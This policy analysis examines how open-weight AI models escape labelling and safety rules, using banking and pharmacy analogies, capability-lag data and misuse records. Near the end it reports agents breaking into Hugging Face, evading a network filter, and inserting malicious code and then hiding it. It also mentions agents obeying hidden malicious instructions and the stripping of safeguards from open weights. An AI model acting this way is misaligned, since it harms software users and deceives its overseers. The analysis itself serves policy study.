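Labels can also be very easy to remove. When Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image model, came out in 2022, its sample program added an invisible watermark after the model made the picture. Users could turn the watermark off by deleting a line of code, without retraining the model.

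A more durable method is to train the model to produce images that already contain the mark. Researchers at Meta did this in 2023 by fine-tuning the part of an image generator that turns its internal calculations into pixels. Their software could still identify more than 90% of the images after they were cropped to a tenth of their original size. The method stops casual users who would delete a line of code, but a determined user who holds the weights can fine-tune that part again or replace it with an unmarked version.

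SB 1000 may cover some people who modify a model without a licence. Someone who alters a model and publishes the result could be said to "produce" a generative system, and would then have labelling duties. This reading would close the gap in the law, but the attorney general would have as much difficulty finding an anonymous modifier as the original developer would.

### Hubs and social media from January 2027

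From 1 January 2027, AB 853 prohibits sites where people download model weights from acting to "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not add the hidden labels the Act requires. The frontier AI laws place no such duty on these sites. Mayer Brown (2025) reads the bill's clumsy definition of a hosting platform as covering any website or app that lets a Californian download a generative system's source code or weights, whether or not it charges for them.

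A hub can block future downloads for everyone at once, which a developer cannot do by revoking a single licence. The duty does not depend on finding the person who removed the label, but it applies only if the hub knows about the fault. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, far too many to test individually, so it would probably act mainly on complaints.

It is also unclear what the hub would have to check. Weights alone do not attach metadata to a file, and the same weights can produce labelled images in one program and unlabelled ones in another. A cautious hub might remove every image model whose developer has not documented a labelling method. Researchers and other users would then lose access to those models, including older ones that nobody maintains. A hub that interpreted "knowingly" narrowly might change almost nothing.

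The penalties are lighter for hubs too. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and under AB 853, each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large online platforms and camera makers. A provider that ignored the Act for 30 days could owe $150,000. Hubs are not on that list, so a hub could argue that leaving a model online for a month is a single violation.

Duties for large online platforms, such as social networks with more than two million monthly users, begin on the same date. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), these platforms must check content for hidden labels, show users what the labels contain and not knowingly remove them. They can ignore labels that do not fit widely adopted standards. They also do not have to determine whether an unlabelled picture came from an AI model, so images from a copy with its labels disabled will look the same as ordinary photographs.

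### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December to do this under the Digital Omnibus. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic imitation of a real person, place or event) must disclose that it is artificial.

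Article 50 also applies to open-source systems. But *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) points out that it binds providers of systems, such as apps and web tools, not developers of the models inside them. A company that publishes only the weights of an image model therefore has no marking duty under Article 50. A start-up in Lyon that builds an app on those weights has that duty, even if the model came without a watermark and its licence does not mention labels.

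This avoids California's difficulty with licences, because the start-up's duty does not depend on what the original developer knows. It also leaves the work to a company that may understand the model less well than its developer. An early draft of the EU's code of practice on marking proposed that signatories releasing open-weight models build a mark into the weights, which would help such companies comply.

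The deepfake rule does not cover someone who runs the weights at home for private purposes, and they may not have received a finished system that adds a mark. Article 50 may therefore have no effect on the images they post.

### China's labelling measures

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers of online AI services must put hidden labels in the metadata of the content they generate, including text. They must also add visible or audible labels where the content could mislead people, as with cloned voices and realistic faces. A provider may leave out the visible label at a user's request if it explains the user's duty to label the content and keeps a record for at least six months.

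App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling materials before listing it. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels. If a file has one, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the content to be synthetic, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected synthetic.

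The last step matters most for open weights, because it can catch output from a model whose labels someone has disabled. It depends on detection software, which can miss synthetic images and mislabel real ones as synthetic. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to offer tools for doing so. But the main labelling duty, like China's filing rules, does not apply to a developer that only posts weights.

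| Who | California | EU, Article 50 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that only publishes an image model's weights | Probably has to provide for hidden labels | No duty | No duty to label output |
| Company with a public app built on those weights | Hidden labels, as a provider or licensee | Machine-readable marks | Hidden labels, and visible ones where content could mislead |
| Site that distributes models or apps | From January 2027, may not knowingly offer systems without hidden labels | No duty | App stores check labelling before listing an app |
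| Large social media platform | From January 2027, must show and preserve standard hidden labels | No duty | Must check for hidden labels and flag suspected content |

### How many systems add labels

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* also examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 of them (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking. Visible labels for deepfakes were rarer. The survey came out in March 2025, more than a year before the duties took effect in California and the EU, so it measures voluntary practice. It also counts systems rather than images. If the 19 systems included the most popular services, the share of AI images marked when generated could have been well above 38%.

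Many of those marks are lost when content is uploaded. In October 2025, The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its standard metadata intact, on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The test covered only one video, but it shows why California and China also impose duties on platforms.

Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* on 18 August, sixteen days after the Act took effect, that some of the checking tools it required were missing. The Act still covered only providers with more than a million monthly users, which are among the easiest for a regulator to find.

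## How much activity escapes when only some firms are regulated

Someone who wants AI images without hidden labels can switch from a service that adds them to a downloaded model. A regulator that checked only the service would overestimate what the labelling rule had achieved. Economists call this shift leakage, and measure it as the share of suppressed activity that reappears where the rule does not apply.

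### The formula

Net reduction = c × r × (1 − L)

Here c is the share of the activity at covered firms before the rule, r is the proportion by which the rule cuts that activity at those firms, and L is leakage.

Suppose closed services provide 70% of all the help that people get from AI models with cyberattacks. A new rule halves that help, and people get 40% of what they lost from open-weight models instead. The figures are invented, but they show the arithmetic:

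0.7 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.21

The total falls by 21%, compared with 35% if there were no leakage. The closed services' own records would show a fall of 50%. For this reason, Seru (2019), a finance professor at Stanford, argued that anyone judging a financial rule must study banks and their less regulated competitors together.

Leakage can exceed 100%. If the open-weight model is free and has no usage limits, people who switch to it may use it more than they used the old service. With leakage of 120%, the rule in the example would increase the total by 7%.

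A rule can also increase harm when leakage is well below 100%, if the activity moves to a more dangerous supplier. Out of every 100 cases in the example, the closed services lose 35 and the open models gain 14. If each of those 14 does three times as much damage, perhaps because nobody is watching for abuse, together they do as much damage as 42 cases on the closed services. That is more than the 35 cases removed, so total harm rises even though total activity falls. With 40% leakage, the rule stops reducing harm once the new supplier is 2.5 times as dangerous as the old one (1 ÷ 0.4).

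A stricter rule cuts more activity at the covered firms, but it also gives their customers more reason to leave. A regulator that raises r therefore cannot assume that L will stay the same.

### British banks and foreign branches

Regulators require banks to fund a minimum share of their risk-adjusted lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. Capital usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a higher requirement tends to reduce lending.

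Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23%. These requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches in Britain. The branches answered to their home regulators, which typically required 8%. A British company could therefore borrow from a bank in Britain that the FSA's capital rules did not cover.

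Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. The FSA might have raised requirements at banks whose loans were already going bad, and those banks might have cut lending anyway. But the FSA mostly looked at a bank's organisation and reporting systems, and the researchers found that changes in bad loans did not predict changes in requirements. They also adjusted for demand, using employment in the industries each bank lent to, but conceded that they could not completely rule out other causes.

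Raising a bank's requirement by one percentage point reduced its lending growth by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The researchers matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When tighter requirements reduced lending growth at those banks by one percentage point, the branch's lending growth rose by about three points.

The branches were much smaller, so this does not mean leakage of 300%. The average branch lent £630 million and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion, but there were more branches. The researchers combined these figures into a rough estimate:

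3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

The branches added about £33 million of lending for every £100 million that the requirements removed from regulated banks. The study covers loans to businesses outside finance, not mortgages. Aiyar and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds. They expect those routes to matter less, since lenders need local knowledge of a borrower and often tailor loan terms.

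Regulators responded by extending the rule to foreign banks through those banks' home regulators. Under the international Basel III agreement, a country can impose an extra capital requirement, or buffer, of up to 2.5% during a lending boom, and other countries are supposed to apply the same requirement to their own banks' loans there. Paul Tucker of the Bank of England had warned in 2011 that a national increase would have less effect if foreign lenders were "completely free to step into the gap".

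### American mortgages

After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks faced stricter capital rules and a wave of lawsuits over mortgages. Non-bank lenders, which economists call shadow banks, do not take deposits and are exempt from bank capital rules. Their share of new home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, according to *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017). Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serve less creditworthy borrowers, their share rose from 45% to 75%.

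To test whether non-banks grew because of regulation or simply because they had better websites, Buchak and colleagues compared places where local banks came under more regulatory pressure with places where they came under less. Banks withdrew more where the pressure was greater, and non-banks partly filled the gap. The 2018 version of the study used a model of the market to estimate that regulation accounted for about 60% of the non-banks' growth and technology for about 30%. The 2017 version estimated 55% and 35%, so the figures are approximate.

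The 60% implies that regulation added about 12 of the 20 percentage points that non-banks gained (0.6 × 20). It is not a leakage rate, because leakage also depends on how much bank lending the rules suppressed. If non-banks replaced only part of that lending, leakage in those places was below 100%.

A rule for banks can even strengthen exempt lenders. Since the crisis, large American banks have had to hold enough assets that they can sell quickly. The rule favoured securities backed by FHA-insured loans, which raised the price of these securities. Non-banks make many of these loans and sell them on, so the higher price gave them cheaper funding. Gete and Reher (2020), in *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending*, attribute 22% of the non-banks' gain in market share between 2013 and 2015 to this effect. That figure covers a shorter period than the 60% and may overlap with it, so the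 two cannot be added together.

American regulators largely tolerated the gap and did not extend bank capital rules to non-banks, but they could influence these lenders through the companies that buy their loans. According to Stanford's *Regulation of the Mortgage Market Must Consider Shadow Banks*, non-banks generally cannot afford to keep the loans they make, so they sell them to government-backed companies. Non-banks could not easily do without these companies, their main buyers, and in 2022 the federal agencies that oversee the trade tightened the financial requirements for lenders that want to take part.

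### Drugs that pharmacies make themselves

Compounding means preparing a medicine for a particular patient, for example by leaving out a dye the patient is allergic to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves manufacturers' drugs before sale but does not review compounded ones. Before 2013, American states regulated pharmacies and the FDA regulated manufacturers. National Law Review's *Controlling Compounding Drug Quality and Security Act* (2013) describes how some compounding companies mixed mass quantities for sale across state lines and fitted neither category.

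One of them was the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts. In 2012 it sent contaminated steroid injections to 75 clinics and other facilities in 23 states, according to Drug Store News' *Cause and effect* (2014). About 14,000 patients received doses. More than 750 developed fungal meningitis, and 64 of them died. This supplier, which was outside the approval system, did far more harm than its share of the market would suggest, though one company's outbreak cannot provide a leakage rate or establish how dangerous compounding is on average.

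Congress responded by creating an intermediate category, the "outsourcing facility", in the Drug Quality and Security Act, which President Obama signed on 27 November 2013. A compounder that chooses to register as one can make large batches without a prescription for each patient, and its drugs are exempt from FDA approval. In return, it must follow the FDA's manufacturing standards, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Compounding* (2014). Ordinary compounding pharmacies remain mainly under state supervision and need a prescription for each patient.

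Registration is voluntary, so the category works only if the right to sell in bulk is worth the cost of inspections and if the FDA catches pharmacies that produce in bulk without registering.

#### Copied weight-loss drugs

That second condition came under pressure after 2022, when demand for the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide exceeded supply. The FDA put both on its shortage list, which allowed pharmacies and outsourcing facilities to make copies. It declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Compounders were supposed to stop, but millions of people were still using their versions in 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Getting Your GLP-1 Online?* (2026).

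Many pharmacies relied on the rule that lets them change an approved drug if a doctor documents that the change makes a significant difference for the patient. Others combined semaglutide with vitamin B12. National Law Review's *Not Joking Around* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FDA warned it might treat that combination as a copy too, but said it would not act against a pharmacy that filled four or fewer prescriptions for a copied drug in a month. The same month, the FDA proposed to stop outsourcing facilities from making copies of these drugs except in a shortage, according to AFP's *US Proposes Restricting Weight-Loss Drug Copies* (2026).

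A federal appeals court upheld the FDA's decision to end the shortages in late August. On 18 September the agency sent its first warning letter accusing a compounding pharmacy of making illegal copies. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the evidence was that some orders gave no medical reason for a change, others repeated the same reason word for word, and the number of orders suggested that the reasons were a pretext.

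Only part of this trade is leakage from drug safety rules. The copies were also cheaper, partly because the originals are patented, and many health insurance plans do not cover the drugs for weight loss. Some patients would presumably have wanted a cheaper version even if approval had cost the manufacturers nothing. But the dispute shows how hard it is to end an exemption once companies have built businesses on it and customers rely on them.

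American officials have also chosen to tolerate a gap. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced a draft policy not to act against pharmacies that compound certain unapproved peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (Lupkin, 2026) reports that the policy covers six peptides. In *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026), HHS justifies the policy by patients' interest in the drugs and the lack of approved products. It may reconsider if a safety problem appears.

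### How far the comparison with AI models holds

In all these markets, leakage depends on whether an exempt supplier offers a good enough substitute. A company that needs a loan with custom terms cannot always use a bond instead, just as a user who needs the best closed model cannot always use an open-weight one.

The mortgage study also suggests that rules may not be the reason every customer leaves. Technology helped non-banks grow, and many businesses might choose cheap Chinese open-weight models even if closed models were unregulated. Leakage includes only users who would have stayed with a covered developer without the rules.

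A rule may also cover only some of a company's operations. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues found that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans to the branch when the subsidiary's capital requirement rose. This shift was larger than the leakage between unrelated firms. An AI company that sells a large closed model and publishes smaller ones for free could similarly steer customers towards whichever has fewer duties, although it would earn less from customers who ran the free models themselves.

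The comparison is weaker on the points in this table.

| | Foreign branches in Britain | American non-bank lenders | Compounders | Developers of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits extra supply | Money to lend | Funding, and buyers for the loans | Ingredients, equipment and staff | Almost nothing for copies; chips for running them |
| Where the supplier is | In Britain, with a regulator abroad | In the United States | In the United States, often with foreign ingredients | Anywhere |
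| What a regulator can stop later | New loans | New loans | New batches, and unused doses through a recall | New downloads from the developer, but not existing copies |

Leakage of a third in British banking is a poor guide to AI. A bank branch has to fund every extra loan, but copying weights costs almost nothing, so an open-weight model can reach new users as fast as they find chips or a host to run it. If such a model is good enough for a task, leakage could be much higher than a third.

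Timing also matters more for AI. When the compounder Apothecary Pharma recalled its tirzepatide injections in September 2026, people could still throw away unused doses. If officials drop the peptide policy, pharmacies will have to stop production or risk enforcement. A government that extends its AI rules after a dangerous open release can apply them to the developer's next model, but the released model will stay in circulation.

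Foreign suppliers are harder to reach too. Reciprocity works in banking because the branch's home regulator agrees to help. The FDA has some power of its own over foreign drug suppliers. Money Talks News' *Is My GLP-1 Safe?* reports that FDA inspectors visited factories in China that make ingredients for copied weight-loss drugs and found black mould and insects at one of them. The agency can refuse such ingredients at the border. But model weights, like encryption source code in the 1990s, arrive over the internet without passing through customs.

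How much AI activity escapes regulation also depends on what the duty requires. Few users will leave a developer because it has to publish a transparency report, since the report takes nothing away from them. A rule that makes a model refuse more requests is much more likely to drive users away.

The users who switch may also not be typical. Suppose a rule cuts off 1,000 people, including ten who want to attack computer systems, and 400 people switch to an open-weight model. If nine of the ten attackers are among those 400, leakage is 40% overall but 90% among attackers. With the coverage and cut from the first example, and assuming all attackers are equally active, the rule reduces AI-assisted attacks by only 3.5% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1). A bank regulator can accept some leakage because it is concerned with total lending, but for a biological weapon, one determined person who switches may matter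 more than thousands who do not.

A researcher could use the suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 to measure leakage in AI, by checking whether hosts of open-weight models gained traffic during the eighteen days when Fable was unavailable and lost it afterwards. The result would be rough, because many users probably moved to other closed models, which stayed on sale, and because people who ran downloaded weights on their own machines would not appear in any host's records.

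## Whether exempt releases defeat the purpose of the rules

A rule can lose some of its effect to leakage and still be worth having. A stronger claim is that models outside the rules make the rules pointless, because anyone who wants to do harm can use one of those models instead. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule aims to reduce a harm.
2. A model outside the rule is a close enough substitute for the models it covers.
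3. The people who would cause the harm would switch to that model.
4. The rule achieves nothing else of value.

If all four are true, the rule is pointless, so its defenders need to refute only one of them.

The argument that exempt releases defeat the purpose of the rules applies mainly to rules against misuse. Safety duties aim to reduce harm, but some disclosure duties have other aims, which substitution cannot defeat. For example, the training summary that the EU requires helps authors and publishers learn what kinds of material Mistral used, and they learn just as much from it if another developer publishes nothing.

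### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the capability lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's test score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

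Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

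In a longer test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results, so a short lag in hacking is not evidence of a short lag in biology.

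The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities and to GPT-5.2 in overall abilities. Opus 4.6 was about four months older than GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.2 was six months older. In May, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

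The later lags reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are at the longer end of AISI's range. In September 2026, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photos of IKEA furniture. In October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on a cyber index.

| Published | Tester | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 3 months |
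| May 2026 | CAISI | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The table does not establish a trend, because the testers used different tasks. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cyber benchmark. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's result.

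*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests could overstate the gap, because researchers who want to keep their questions private may run open-weight models through third-party hosts, and some hosts may run them badly.

The lag also cannot be used to predict when open-weight developers will match today's best closed models. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By then, Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60. AISI adds that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured, and that it cannot predict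 from its results whether open-weight models will repeat them.

### Whether a model a few months behind is close enough

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a few months can matter. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and asked it to write programs to exploit them. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

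On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten could be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

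1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But a real company might notice the failed attempts, and the simulated one had no defenders or penalties for setting off alarms.

Weaker models are already good enough for some attacks. Software developers sometimes publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models were six months further ahead, but that lead does little to protect Firefox users. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues more generally that risk depends on what Chinese systems can do, not just on how far behind they are.

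Differences in safeguards also narrow the practical gap. The testers switched off some of the closed models' protections to measure what they could do, but ordinary customers get those models with the protections on. Users of published weights can remove the protections themselves. Even unaltered, GLM-5.2 never refused to help write exploits in CAISI's tests, although it refused most openly malicious requests. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a current closed model that refuses to help.

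Many of these substitutes also fall outside the rules because their developers used too little computing power to train them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the American one. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, six points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took more than five times as much computing to train.

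The premise that exempt models are close substitutes is thus true for a growing list of tasks. It was false in July 2026 for the hardest kind of browser exploit, and there is too little public evidence to say whether it is true for biological weapons.

### Who uses open-weight models

Downloads show that open-weight models are popular, and that many come from China. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44% and 28% for popular new models in 2025. Downloads don't measure use, because one company may download the same file many times while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

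Data on requests come closer to measuring use. On 20 November 2026, two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It includes a figure from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

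That figure covers only OpenRouter, so it may overstate the open-weight share of all American AI use. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic, and a service for switching between models probably attracts customers who care about price. The committees warn that the figure could also understate the share, because OpenRouter has no record of companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports the committees' finding that Chinese models are widespread in the American economy but hard to track.

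Most of these users do not seem to be avoiding safety rules. The committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drove adoption, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered it "limited flexibility". Some users may go back to American models. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on a Kimi model, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

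AI Central's newsletter *The Undercut* claims that American firms' use of Chinese models surged during the suspension of Fable in June 2026. But those models had held more than 30% of OpenRouter's business traffic every week since February, and GLM-5.2 came out four days after the suspension began. GLM-5.2's daily traffic on Vercel, another platform, grew 27-fold in its first week there. The suspension may have contributed to the growth, but these figures cannot separate its effect from that of a cheap and capable new model.

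#### Documented misuse

Ordinary customers matter less to a rule against misuse than the few people who intend harm. The best-documented cyberattacks using AI involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets.

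Anthropic could describe these attacks because the requests passed through its servers. If the same people had run downloaded weights, nobody would have had such a record. A count of known cases by distribution route therefore reflects who can observe misuse more than where it happens. Still, capable attackers chose a monitored closed model in 2025, when open-weight alternatives were available. They may have thought the better model was worth the risk of detection.

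Criminals have used both open-weight and closed models. WormGPT, a tool sold in 2023 for writing fraudulent emails, was reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found newer versions that ran on the open-weight Mixtral and on xAI's closed Grok. Offenders who make sexual images of children favour open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that they were running openly available image models on their own computers.

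Switching to an exempt release takes little effort. Someone without suitable hardware can buy access from a third-party host, though the host may notice what they are doing. Running a capable model privately is also getting easier, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. A trained attacker with a plan will probably switch, but a teenager who asks a chatbot for malware on impulse may give up after a refusal. No public study measures how many people give up at that point.

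### The marginal risk argument

Supporters of open weights often reply that a release is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do (its marginal risk). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed that anyone claiming such a danger should name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and give evidence of what the open model adds. They should also say how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions.

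MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model that had no safeguards how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, and that it answered. To judge how much risk the model adds, one would need to know whether the answer was correct and whether it helped more than a library would.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what attackers can already use, so equal test scores are not enough to measure it. Suppose a new open-weight model is as good at hacking as a closed one. The release adds little risk if both are equally available to attackers, but it may add a lot if the closed model refuses dangerous requests and its developer bans people who persist.

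The baseline for comparison also rises with each release. Suppose each new open-weight model raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack by one percentage point over the previous model, and officials allow any release that adds no more than that. They would approve ten such releases in a row, and each decision would look reasonable on its own, but the novice's chance would rise by ten points in total.

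When a government decides whether to block one model, it makes sense to compare it with what people can already download, because blocking a copy of something freely available achieves little. When it decides which models its rules should cover, it should compare what would happen under each policy, including all the releases each would allow. A model's low marginal risk can therefore justify leaving that model alone, but not permanently exempting every open-weight model.

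### What a partial rule can still achieve

#### Delaying misuse

A delay of months can prevent harm if defenders use the time, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time for them.

Suppose defenders need four months to fix the most serious flaws that a new closed model can find, and open-weight models catch up after six. Safeguards on the closed model then protect defenders until the repairs are done. If the repairs take nine months, attackers with open-weight models have three months to exploit the remaining flaws, instead of the nine they would have had without safeguards on the closed model. Open-weight models lag with or without the rule, but the lag doesn't protect anyone if attackers can freely use the closed model in the meantime.

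Open-weight models can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 did after the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. His objection also limits the value of delay, since a hospital may not be able to adapt even in six months. Delay helps even less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and laboratory controls can take years.

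#### Preventing loss of control

The argument from substitution works poorly for accidents. A criminal can respond to a rule by choosing another model, but nobody chooses a model in order to have it escape by accident. If a law makes OpenAI secure its test environment, that environment is no less secure because Kimi K3 exists.

The serious agent incidents of 2026 mostly involved closed models under test, including Meta's Muse Spark and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. MacCarthy adds AISI's report of an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. Rules that bind only the largest closed developers would still cover most of the companies behind these incidents.

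The record may exaggerate the difference between closed and open models, because closed developers had the most capable agents and some of them published what went wrong. Companies that switch to open-weight models may also take on new risks. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their material. This result applies only to the versions tested, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. In the 2026 assessment, none of the publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2.

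Rules for developers do little about such failures at a customer's site, but customers can reduce the risk themselves. DoorDash, for instance, told the House committees that it treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

#### Informing the public and learning from incidents

A report about one model is still useful when other developers publish nothing. If OpenAI discloses that an agent got around a network filter, other developers, including those that release open weights, can check their own filters.

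Gaps in coverage still make the information less complete, and publishing weights does not fill them. The share of popular open models on Hugging Face whose developers disclosed their training data fell from almost 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to The Decoder. If American companies send most of their requests to models without transparency reports, the existing reports will describe a shrinking part of the market. Regulators may also get a distorted picture of incidents, because they would receive many reports from monitored closed services and few about private copies.

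Even with exempt releases, the rules therefore still have value for loss of control, public information and learning from incidents. For misuse, they lose their value only where an open-weight model already gives attackers the help they need, because a rule meant to keep an ability from determined attackers does little once anyone can download a model with that ability.

### Relaxation clauses in companies' own policies

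Exempt releases can also lead developers that are bound by the rules to weaken their own precautions. Some companies have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI included such a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the competitor's.

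Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. The rationale was that if another company had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk to the closed developer. They could take effect soon after an open release, since a capable model whose safeguards anyone can remove clearly lacks comparable safeguards. The security exception in the EU's code of practice works similarly.

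Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks do not necessarily stop them from lowering their safeguards. Under California's SB 53, a large developer whose published framework contains a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards could do so and still be following the framework. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder. The US House of Representatives text counts a significant change in how a developer reduces catastrophic risk as a "material modification" of its framework, even if the wording stays the same. The developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The new under secretary of commerce would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and could use them to restrict such clauses.

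#### Assistance that is "not publicly available"

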